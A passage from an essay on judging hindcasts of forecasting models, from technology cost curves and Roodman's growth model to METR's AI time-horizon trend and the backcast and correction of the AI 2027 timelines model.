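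The study used a five-year window for every technology, chosen because a short window leaves room for many forecasts. Longer windows, up to 16 years, turned out to give smaller errors. A hindcaster can likewise fix the window for a reason unrelated to accuracy, then show how the results change with other windows.

The 8,212 errors are far from independent. A forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 and one made in 1991 for the same year share nine years of shocks, so one unusual decade can produce dozens of large errors. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by simulating an artificial technology for each real one, with the same length of record, average trend and volatility. They then made the same set of forecasts on the artificial data and averaged the errors. They repeated this many times to find how large the errors should be if the model is right. The artificial forecasts overlap exactly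 as the real ones do, so the comparison allows for the overlap.

In the simplest version of the model, theory also gives the expected squared error, measured in units of the variance of one year's change:

$$\frac{m-1}{m-3}\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

Here m is the number of yearly changes in the window. The τ inside the brackets comes from new shocks after the vantage date, and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated trend. With a five-year window, the two terms are equal at five years ahead, but at ten years ahead the second term is twice as large as the first. So if a growth rate is fitted to five years of AI data and extended for ten, most of the expected squared error comes from the estimate of the trend, even if the true trend never changes.

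The actual errors grew with the forecast horizon in the way the theory predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the simplest version implies. Farmer and Lafond matched the errors well by letting part of each year's shock carry over into the next. They found no significant bias in forecasts of up to 11 years. Beyond that, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although few records were long enough to test this.

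Farmer and Lafond still used hindsight in choosing which technologies to test. They started with 66 and dropped 13 whose full records showed no statistically significant improvement. The excluded technologies include crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster working from an early date could not have known which technologies would stop improving, so the published errors are probably smaller than the errors that forecaster would have made.

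They also chose the strength of the carry-over, 0.63, to match the errors they observed. Averaging the estimates from individual technologies gave only 0.25, which fitted the errors noticeably worse. Because they chose the carry-over to fit the errors, the match in the errors' average size is weak evidence for the model. The match in how errors grow over 20 horizons is better evidence, since adjusting one number can do little to change the shape of the whole curve.

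A rolling hindcast of a single AI milestone still has only one outcome, but it can show whether a good result depended on a lucky start date. The hindcaster can plot the predicted milestone date against the start date. If the prediction gets about a year later for every year the start date advances, the model resembles a useless one that always puts the milestone twenty years ahead.

### A model of world output meets each new data point

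David Roodman's model of economic history shows how different a fit to the whole record can look from a test at successive dates. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, wanted to know what 12,000 years of growth imply about this century. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, assumes that a larger economy tends to grow faster. Informally, the model is

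$$\text{growth rate} = s\,Y^{B} + \delta + \text{random shock}$$

where Y is world output, s and δ are constants, and the preferred estimate of B is 0.55. Each doubling of output therefore multiplies the first term by about 1.5. Extended forwards, output becomes infinite in a median year of 2047. Roodman doesn't take this literally, but reads it as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than the past two centuries suggest.

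When Roodman fitted the model to all the data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 simulated histories. This apparently close fit is weak evidence that the model can predict the timing of any particular change, because the simulated histories vary enormously. In a sample of twenty, one economy took off by 3000 BCE and some had still not done so by 5000 CE.

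Roodman then gave the model a harder test, scoring it on 14 data points from 1600 to 2019 and fitting it each time only to the earlier points. For 1820, he fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual world output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of those paths, so the model would have given only a 5 per cent chance of growth that fast.

If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would scatter evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one to the next. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 were all above the 90th percentile, and the four points since 1990 were low. In 14 random draws, the chance of three consecutive values above the 90th percentile is about 1 per cent. Roodman concluded that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts. Neither failure is visible in the fit to the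 full record.

Percentiles are a good way to score any forecast that comes as a probability curve, as Bio Anchors does. If the curve had reached 95 per cent by the year a milestone arrived, the forecast had put most of its probability on earlier years. Repeated scores close to 0 or 100 suggest that the ranges are too narrow, while scores that always fall near 50 suggest that they are too wide. However, a single milestone gives only one percentile, which isn't enough to distinguish a poor model from an unlikely event.

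Roodman's test still involved some hindsight. Nobody in 1820 had a figure for world output, and economists reconstructed the series much later. For dates before 1500, Roodman filled gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. In his series, income per person therefore falls slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death.

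The first year of data is also a choice, and it can determine how likely the model makes past growth look. When Roodman started the series in 1 million BCE, the fitted model gave a 98 per cent chance that growth would never take off. When he started in 10,000 BCE, takeoff was almost certain. He prefers the later start for sensible reasons. It avoids the most speculative population figures and falls after the evolution of language, which may have changed how ideas spread. The forecast from 2019 moved much less, with median dates of 2041 to 2060 across three of the versions he fitted.

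### A backtest of AI capability forecasts

AI forecasters can check their forecasts against more outcomes if they predict test scores instead of one distant event. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) backtested several ways of predicting such scores on 38 language models and six benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, science and following instructions.

They sorted the language models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and finally fitted it to the first three and tested it on the fourth. Statisticians call this series of three splits into past and future an expanding window, because each fit keeps the old data and adds new data.

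Pimpale and colleagues first compared four measures that might predict a benchmark score. The errors below are root-mean-square errors, which give the typical size of a miss. A perfect benchmark score is 1, so an error of 0.08 is about eight percentage points.

| Measure used to predict the score | Error |
|---|---|
| General ability, calculated from the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Elo rating, from users' choices between two models' answers | 0.080 |
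| Training computation | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

These figures don't tell us how well anyone could have forecast the scores, because the researchers supplied each later model's true rating, ability or computation. A forecaster in the past would have had to predict those as well. A second test came closer to real forecasting. It started from release date or training computation and went to the benchmark score, either directly or by first predicting the Elo rating or general ability:

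| Intermediate step | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| General ability | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Release date was the worst measure in the first test but gave the two best results in the second. The first test scored all the models, while the second scored only frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. Release date probably predicts small models' scores poorly, because these models can come out late and still score badly. A hindcaster who chooses which models to score after seeing the errors could therefore make either method look best.

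The procedure avoided some obvious leaks. When calculating general ability, Pimpale and colleagues left out the benchmark they were predicting and used only models released by that point. But they made other choices with the whole dataset available:

- They included only models that had both benchmark scores and an Elo rating, which favours models that people continued to find interesting.
- An Elo rating depends on which other models are in the comparison. Unless someone saved the ratings at the time, an older model's rating reflects later competitors.
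- They assumed that ability rises in a straight line over time and that benchmark scores follow an S-curve. The S-curve came from earlier research on similar models, and they judged the straight line on the full set of frontier models.
- They picked a method for their real forecasts after seeing all six results. They used the second best, which goes through Elo ratings, because almost every public frontier model has one.

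The last choice probably did little damage, since Pimpale and colleagues had a practical reason for it and only six methods to choose from. The short test periods are a bigger limitation. Some lasted only two months, so the backtest provides almost no evidence about forecasts several years ahead, as they acknowledge.

### Giving the model the true later inputs

The first of those two tests was a conditional hindcast. Researchers in other fields have used such tests for decades. They can be very useful if readers understand what information from after the start date the hindcaster gave the model.

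In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested the rule that a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its total production to date doubles. For solar panels, the fall was about 23 per cent. They reused Farmer and Lafond's procedure on 51 technologies, but assumed that forecasters knew future production. Even with this information, the rule did only slightly better than extending the trend in cost over time.

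When production grows steadily, knowing total production is hardly different from knowing the date. For solar panels, the logarithm of total production grew by about 0.318 a year, and the logarithm of cost fell by 0.38 for each unit of that growth. Multiplying the two gives a fall of 0.121 a year in the logarithm of cost, almost exactly the plain time trend.

Hindcasts of AI models face the same difficulty. If training computation grew steadily, a forecasting model given the true figures may predict progress well even if ability depended on something else that grew over the same years, such as the number of researchers. Lafond and colleagues show that uneven growth in production makes the link between production and cost easier to measure. Similarly, the stall in the largest training runs after 2018 is more informative about the effect of computation than a decade of smooth growth.

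Climate scientists use conditional scoring because a projection can fail for two reasons. The physics may be wrong, or people may emit more or less greenhouse gas than the modellers assumed. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. All were real forecasts, so nobody had to reconstruct them. They first compared projected and observed warming over time. They then compared the warming per unit of forcing, which is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences:

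$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\text{change in temperature}}{\text{change in forcing}}$$

The factor of 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with observed warming over time, and 14 were on the second measure.

The best-known case is the middle scenario that James Hansen and colleagues published in 1988, which overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Its forcing rose 27 per cent faster than actual forcing. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 shows that the scenario overestimated warming per unit of forcing by about 21 per cent, which was within the margin of error.

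Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and a score below 0 means that the projection did worse than assuming no change at all. Allowing for forcing changed some of these scores a great deal:

| Projection | Skill on warming over time | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Hansen and colleagues, 1988, middle scenario | 0.48 | 0.79 |
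| First report of the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

Mitchell's projection did worse on the second measure because two errors had cancelled out on the first. Several models of the early 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts instantly to forcing, which made them too sensitive. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too weak. In an AI hindcast, supplying the true growth rate would reveal an error in the anchor that an error in the growth rate had offset.

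Supplying true inputs did not improve the average skill score, which was 0.69 on both measures, although the number of projections counted as consistent rose from 10 on the first to 14 on the second. Part of that increase may come from wider margins of error, because past forcing is itself uncertain. There is also no obvious way to make the correction, according to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, because different kinds of forcing have different effects and the contribution of small airborne particles is poorly known. A hindcaster who supplies "true" algorithmic progress has a similar problem, because published rates differ widely.

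A successful conditional hindcast supports the link between the supplied inputs and the outcome, within the range of conditions tested. It doesn't show that anyone could have forecast the date of the outcome. Hansen's projection was useful evidence about physics, but it would have given someone planning sea defences in 1988 a forecast that was 54 per cent too high.

The hindcaster also needs a reason for supplying the true values of some inputs and not others. Climate modellers can reasonably supply actual emissions because these depend on human decisions that their physics doesn't cover. This reason is weaker for a model meant to predict when AI will reach some level, since much of the answer depends on spending and algorithms. In Davidson's Takeoff Speeds model, algorithmic progress speeds up partly because AI improves, so supplying the true rate of progress reveals some of the outcome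 the model is supposed to predict.

Publishing both scores is safest, as the IPCC's *Assessing past projections of global temperature change* does by plotting prominent projections against time and against forcing. The hindcaster should decide which inputs to supply before seeing which ones caused the forecast's error.

### Can the data that shaped a model also confirm it?

Climate modellers can't simulate every cloud, so they represent clouds and other small-scale processes with adjustable parameters. They sometimes tune these parameters until the model reproduces the known climate. Hausfather and colleagues give this as a reason to score old projections, since hindcasts from newer models are not always independent of the tuning. Their reason doesn't settle whether a good match to data the modellers already knew has any value.

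One view is that a model's match with data used to tune it is no evidence for the model. If the modellers would have kept adjusting the model until it matched the temperature record, the match was guaranteed. On this view, only data that played no part in building the model can test it.

The other answer is that the strength of the evidence depends on how probable the model made the data before any tuning, regardless of the order of events. Suppose that each of two models has ten equally plausible settings. The first reproduces the observed warming with eight of them and the second with two. After tuning, both match the warming perfectly. But before tuning, the warming had a probability of 0.8 under the first model and 0.2 under the second, so it favours the first by four to one. The same data can therefore be used to choose a setting and still provide evidence for one model over another.

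The second answer seems right in principle, and it explains what is right about the first. A model flexible enough to match any outcome spreads its probability over all of them, so it gets little credit for matching the one that occurred. In practice, this answer has the same problem as the random-settings comparison, because whoever lists the plausible settings already knows how AI developed.

As with Bio Anchors, hindsight can also affect the choice of equations. Roodman refitted his parameters at every date, so the 1820 test used no later data to set them. But he chose the form of the model in 2020, knowing that growth had accelerated over the long run. Refitting can't undo that choice, so a match with the past should count for less when someone designed the model after the events it is tested on.

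### Registering forecasts in advance

The only complete protection against look-ahead bias is to make the forecast before the outcome occurs. Daniel and colleagues note that their index-membership problem disappears when analysts assess a strategy in real time, because they see each change in the index as it happens. A registered forecast gives a model the same protection. The forecaster deposits a dated copy of the code, inputs, predictions and scoring rule with someone else and does not change them afterward.

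Earthquake researchers have already made this change. For a test in California, several groups submitted forecasts before the start of 2006. They divided the state and its surroundings into thousands of small cells and gave the expected number of earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or above in each over the next five years. Nobody could adjust a forecast after an earthquake. By the end of 2010 there had been 31 such earthquakes, but many were linked to a single large one just across the Mexican border, so the researchers had fewer than 31 independent outcomes even after five years.

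Forecasts of AI progress can also be registered in advance. In early 2025 Pimpale and colleagues used their backtested method to forecast scores for January 2026 on three tests of AI agents. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, they predicted 54 per cent for models with simple supporting software and 87 per cent for the best available set-ups. Anyone can score these predictions without having to consider whether the researchers already knew the results, and the wait for those results was less than a year.

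Longer-range forecasts take much longer to test. The same paper predicted that AI agents would match human experts on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research, around December 2026, with a 95 per cent interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Almost any date in the next six years would fall within that interval, so a single result would be weak evidence for or against the method.

At the hit rates used earlier, each independent registered hit multiplies the odds that the model is informative by four. Three hits in a row would raise a reader's confidence that it is informative from 50 per cent to about 98 per cent. This would take roughly three years if there is one outcome a year, or fifteen if there is one every five years.

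Forecasters can shorten the wait by registering intermediate predictions, such as the size of next year's largest training run, the price of computation and scores on several benchmarks. These test the inputs and the early part of the path, but not the anchor for transformative AI. Forecasters also have to leave the registered model unchanged. If they publish an update every few months, as the AI Futures Project does, they need to keep scoring the old versions, because each new version has no track record yet.

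## Judging hindcasts that have been published

Very few hindcasts of AI progress models have been published. The two best-documented ones both date from 2025 and use METR's time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR's researchers extended their trend backwards to see whether it held for older systems. Later that year, a critic ran the model behind *AI 2027* backwards and found that it fitted the past badly.

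### METR extends its trend back to 2019

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, began with nine AI systems from 2023 and 2024 and two collections of tasks. HCAST contains mostly software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and RE-Bench contains machine-learning research problems that take about eight hours. Across all nine systems, time horizons doubled about every six months. Only two of the systems came from 2023, and without them the doubling time fell to about three months, so any extrapolation depended heavily on those two systems.

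Older systems could help settle the matter, but they failed almost everything in both collections. To measure GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, the team therefore wrote a third collection, made up of tasks that take people less than a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. From 2019 to 2025, horizons doubled every 207 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. From 2023 to 2025, without the short tasks, they doubled every 172 days. Kwa and colleagues concluded that the recent trend "retrodicts" the longer one, since the difference was within the margin of error.

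A rough calculation shows how strict this test was. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Going back six years from there gives:

| Doubling time | Doublings in six years | Implied horizon in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 24 | 0.0004 seconds |
| 172 days | 12.7 | 1 second |
| 207 days | 10.6 | 4 seconds |

GPT-2, from 2019, had a measured horizon of 2 seconds. The older systems therefore rule out three months as the rate for the whole period, but they don't show whether it was 172 days or 207.

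Extending a trend backwards is a fair way to check whether two years of data reflected a temporary burst, but it only partly tests forecasting, because a forecaster has to predict new data from old. METR's figures also allow a crude forward test. The time horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 8.6 minutes for a GPT-4 version from November 2023, which is eight doublings, or one every seven months. At that rate, the best horizon in April 2025 would have been about 45 minutes, and 110 minutes would have arrived about nine months late. A trend can therefore pass a backward test and still give a late forecast.

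Later forecasts ran into the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast made when the longest measured horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The forecaster raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, but about a month later thought even that was too low. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days on its revised tasks, compared with 165 on the old ones. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* points out that the evidence for a speed-up in 2024 originally consisted of six data points, and that the update confirmed the speed-up. Kwa and colleagues were right to distrust a three-month doubling time based on so little data, but the older systems made the slower rate look like a safer forecast than it was.

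### What building the tasks afterwards leaves open

The team sensibly wrote all 71 short tasks before trying any AI system on them, and developed the prompt on a separate set. They then dropped five tasks because more than one person had failed each. They also reported the awkward three-month result, which many researchers would have left out.

But Kwa and colleagues already knew roughly how capable the old systems were. They concentrated on tasks of 2 to 15 seconds to measure GPT-2 and GPT-3, which left few tasks between those and the several-minute tasks in HCAST. GPT-3.5 solved 95 per cent of the short tasks and 1 per cent of HCAST, so its horizon falls somewhere in the gap, and the fitted curve largely determines where. GPT-2 solved 40 per cent of the short tasks, but many were multiple-choice, and a guess on some of them had a 25 per cent chance of being right. The method doesn't correct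 for guessing, although they say this doesn't meaningfully affect their results.

The human times come from different groups too. METR's own employees did the short tasks in a web app that timed them precisely, while outside contractors did the long ones. If the employees were twice as fast as the contractors would have been, the oldest horizons are half as long as they should be, and the doubling time is closer to 230 days than 207.

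A second test in the same paper shows how much the result can depend on the way task times are measured. Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis on SWE-bench Verified, where human annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who knew the code. The strongest of six systems had a horizon six times as long as the weakest on METR's tasks, but 62 times as long on SWE-bench Verified. The team thinks the annotators underestimated how long the easy tasks take. Four tasks that the annotators had put at under 15 minutes took METR's testers between 8 and 84 minutes.

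OpenAI had withdrawn the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the team tested later replacements that OpenAI advertised as equally good and plotted them at the original release dates. If the replacements were better, the early horizons are too long and the measured growth is too slow. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. A setting in the curve-fitting had tended to lower weak systems' horizons and raise strong ones', which makes growth look slightly too fast.

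Kwa and colleagues also chose their metric with hindsight. They credit earlier writers with the idea of measuring AI by the length of tasks, and Cotra's 2020 report used a similar measure. But a forecaster in 2019 would have had little reason to choose software tasks in particular, and Kwa and colleagues expect horizons to differ in fields such as law and mathematics.

### A reanalysis of the same measurements

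METR's method assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, instead estimated the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally hard. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart. On groups of tasks left out of the fitting, their method predicted success better than METR's by all 12 of their measures.

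The new estimates differ most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some fall outside METR's original confidence intervals. These include the GPT-4 versions that begin the 172-day trend. The best systems passed through most of the flat region during 2024, when Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6 minutes and o1 had one of 39 minutes. A modest improvement could have moved them through it quickly, which may explain part of the three-month doubling time but not all of the speed-up, since rapid growth continued well beyond 30 minutes.

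Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They calculated a general ability score for each system, and after rescaling, these scores almost exactly matched METR's horizons. METR's trend therefore seems to be a good record of how fast AI improved at these tasks, even if the horizons in minutes are doubtful for GPT-4-era systems. The results for old and new systems still broadly agree, but the 172-day rate is less certain than it looked.

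### Running the *AI 2027* model backwards

The AI Futures Project published a timelines model with *AI 2027* in April 2025. The model forecasts when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and at lower cost. In June, a computational physicist writing as titotal published a critique that included a backcast, which runs the model backward in time from its 2025 starting point.

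The critique concentrated on the simpler of the model's two methods, which extends METR's horizons for an 80 per cent success rate until they reach the level that a superhuman coder would need. The forecasters gave a probability of about 45 per cent to an accelerating curve. The horizon starts at 15 minutes and first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite period:

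$$4.5 + 4.5 \times 0.9 + 4.5 \times 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{4.5}{0.1} = 45 \text{ months}$$

After t months the horizon is

$$H(t) = 15 \text{ minutes} \times \left(1 - \frac{t}{45}\right)^{-6.6}$$

so it becomes infinite around the start of 2029. As titotal pointed out, the starting horizon has no effect on that date. Someone could start from a nanosecond and still reach infinity in 45 months. The forecasters replied that anyone who assumes a less capable starting system should also assume a slower first doubling, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, not on the calendar. This is a reasonable defence of the idea, but it means that nobody should change the starting horizon in the model without changing the doubling time too.

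The accelerating curve fits the past fairly well by itself. For GPT-3, released 58 months before the starting date, the formula gives about 4 seconds, compared with a measured 2 seconds. When titotal fitted this type of curve to METR's data, the best-fitting parameters were close to those the forecasters chose.

The backcast went wrong because the model contains a second acceleration. It assumes that AI speeds up AI research, from 1.1 times the normal pace in 2025 to 8.5 times (Lifland's median) when a superhuman coder arrives. Let p be the fraction of the way from the first point to the second, with negative values for the past. The published code calculated the speed-up as

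$$1.1 \times \left(\frac{8.5}{1.1}\right)^{p}$$

For p = −0.3, this gives 0.6, about what titotal found for 2022. The model therefore implied that research in 2022 had gone at about 60 per cent of the pace of research without AI. One of the forecasters, Nikola Jurkovic, had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster between 2022 and 2024. Because research was slow in the model's past, horizons also shrank too slowly as the model ran backwards, so its horizons for older AI systems were much longer than those METR had measured.

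### The reply and what the forecasters changed

The forecasters agreed that a speed-up below 1 made no sense and traced it to a coding error. They had meant to apply the exponential growth only to the part of the speed-up above 1:

$$1 + 0.1 \times \left(\frac{7.5}{0.1}\right)^{p}$$

For p = −0.3, this gives 1.03. It also lowers the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder from 3.1 to 1.9. This correction alone moved the median date nine months later. Lifland's median for this method moved from August 2027 to November 2029 after the group made the correction, fixed faults that another critic, Peter Johnson, had found, and added a few small improvements of its own. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to about 30 per cent. The group paid both critics $500 and added a warning that the forecast relied heavily on intuition. It rejected most of titotal's other criticisms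 and argued that an imperfect model is still better than intuition alone.

A reader of titotal's blog objected that it is unfair to extrapolate the speed-up below 1. The speed-up is for research using AI tools, relative to research done by hand. If the tools of 2022 would have slowed researchers down, researchers would not have used them, so the true speed-up could never have been less than 1.

The objection is right about history, but the published code is still wrong. Suppose the forecasters had kept their formula and replaced every value below 1 with 1. The values for the past would then have looked fine, but the speed-up halfway to a superhuman coder would still have been 3.1, making the forecast too early. The impossible value in the past was useful because it revealed a mistake that also affected the forecast.

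The original failure is stronger evidence than most successful hindcasts. The forecasters had already seen METR's measurements when they chose their settings. Such hindsight usually improves a model's fit to the past, so it is unlikely to explain why this model fit badly. The forecasters also repeated titotal's test with their full range of settings and got a similar result.

The corrected backcast is weaker evidence, because the group changed the formula after seeing it fail. Before looking at the corrected results, six people, including Kokotajlo and Lifland, took the useful precaution of estimating how much each past AI system had sped up research. The new formula's results roughly matched their estimates. But the estimates were opinions, some from the people who had built the model, so the match mainly shows that the model now fits what the six believe.

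The correction also brought the accelerating curve much closer to METR's horizons, but the ordinary exponential curve fitted the three oldest systems worse than before. The forecasters attribute the accelerating curve's improvement largely to luck, since they hadn't tested the backcast before publication. They say they give less weight to systems older than GPT-3.5 because METR's short tasks seem different in kind from the others. That is a fair reason, but they had also left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off a chart published with *AI 2027*, and titotal noted that the curve looked worse with them included. Hindcasters should decide which data points count before seeing how well they fit.

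That chart had another problem, because its curve didn't come from the timelines model. It was a simplified illustration with a coding error of its own. Scott Alexander and Kokotajlo cited new AI systems that landed near the curve as tentative support for the forecast. The group apologised, but said the model's real central path was lower in 2025, so the new results would have looked even more favourable beside it. Even if that is right, comparing the results with the illustrative curve didn't test the forecast.

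### Different curves through the same points

Fixing the code doesn't show that the accelerating curve is right. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's data. The curves fitted the past almost equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached the same conclusion with a more thorough statistical analysis. Four shapes fitted METR's newer measurements about equally well, but implied very different average dates for two milestones:

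| Shape of growth | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law, slightly accelerating | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic, accelerating | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. The data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contain almost no information about when or whether that would happen.

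A METR researcher replied that the measurements go back to 2019, and that the older ones would probably favour exponential or slightly accelerating growth. Moss then added the older systems. The four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the combined data had a visible kink that a single smooth curve fitted poorly. The kink also weakens METR's retrodiction, because a straight line can agree with both halves of a kinked record within the margin of error without describing either half very well.

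Kwa and colleagues had also tried linear and hyperbolic growth, which fitted poorly. They decided against curves with more parameters than the exponential, because these would probably have overfitted the data from only 12 frontier systems. The AI Futures forecasters accepted that the data can't settle the question, and said they favoured acceleration mainly for conceptual reasons. For example, an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. Kwa and colleagues make the same argument about AGI. But the argument doesn't show when growth will depart from the exponential, and the forecast date depends on that.

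For their next model, the forecasters assumed that each doubling would be 8 per cent easier than the last. They rejected a figure of 30 per cent partly because it gave a poor backcast. This is a sensible use of past data, but because they used the record up to 2025 to help choose the figure, a good fit to that record is no longer an independent test of the new model.

### No full model run from before 2020

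A limited search found no published hindcast that runs a complete timelines or takeoff model from a date before 2020. The closest substitutes test something else. Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg used much simpler models, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* scores growth assumptions that Cotra and Davidson had already published. Crox's update forecasts from 2025 onward, and the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues predicts only benchmark scores.

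This absence doesn't count against the models, but it means that neither side of the argument about how well Bio Anchors fits the past has a calculation to support it. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE both estimate the computation needed for AGI by the same method as Bio Anchors. A careful hindcast of that method would therefore be useful evidence about all three.

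A hindcast from 2010 to 2020 would reveal much less about takeoff. The AI Futures forecasters and their colleagues estimated that AI had sped up AI research by only about 9 per cent when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025. Between 2010 and 2020 the speedup would be close to zero, so a takeoff model would behave almost exactly like a model that left it out. Even a perfect result would provide almost no evidence about how quickly AI progress accelerates once AI does much of the research.

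The first such hindcast to appear could also be the best of several attempts, so readers should ask its author about earlier ones.

### The published cases compared

The table shows where hindsight could still have affected each case. It includes the capability backtest by Pimpale and colleagues for comparison.

| Case | Later data | Choice of yardstick | Assumptions | Unreported variants | Choice of dates |
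|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrodiction by Kwa and colleagues | Partly open: blind task-writing, but later stand-ins for two old systems | Open: software tasks, chosen afterwards | Partly open: curve shape judged on the full record | Mostly closed: the team reported the three-month result | Partly open: one main split, at 2023 |
| Backcast by titotal | Open: measurements from 2025 | Open: taken from the forecasters | Open, but the model still missed | Mostly closed: showed both main curves | Partly open: research speed-up checked mainly for 2022 |
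| AI Futures Project's corrected backcast | Open: measurements from 2025 | Open: same as before | Open: formula changed after the miss | Mostly closed: showed results before and after the fix | Open: less weight on the oldest systems |
| Backtest by Pimpale and colleagues | Partly open: ratings that depend on later competitors | Partly open: six benchmarks | Partly open: straight-line growth judged on all the data | Mostly closed: reported all six methods | Mostly closed: three successive splits |

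All three time-horizon cases also lack a comparison with a simple rival forecast from the same date. The *HINDCAST* test of language models made such a comparison, using the prediction market's price at the same moment as the rival to each forecast. For time horizons, the rival could be a straight line through the measurements available at the vantage date.

### Questions to ask about a new hindcast

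1. Which of the data, tests and AI systems did not yet exist at the vantage date?
2. Who chose the yardstick, and what else might a forecaster have chosen at the time?
3. Did the hindcaster fix the formula and settings before seeing the fit, and does a dated file prove it?
4. How many variants did the hindcaster try, and what dates did the others give?
5. Does the model also work from other start dates, and forwards from old data as well as backwards from new?
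6. Which other curves fit the same points, and how far apart are their forecasts?
7. Did the published chart come from the model's own code?
8. How much better did the model do than a simple trend line from the same date?
9. What did the hindcaster change after a miss, and did they publish the results from before the change?
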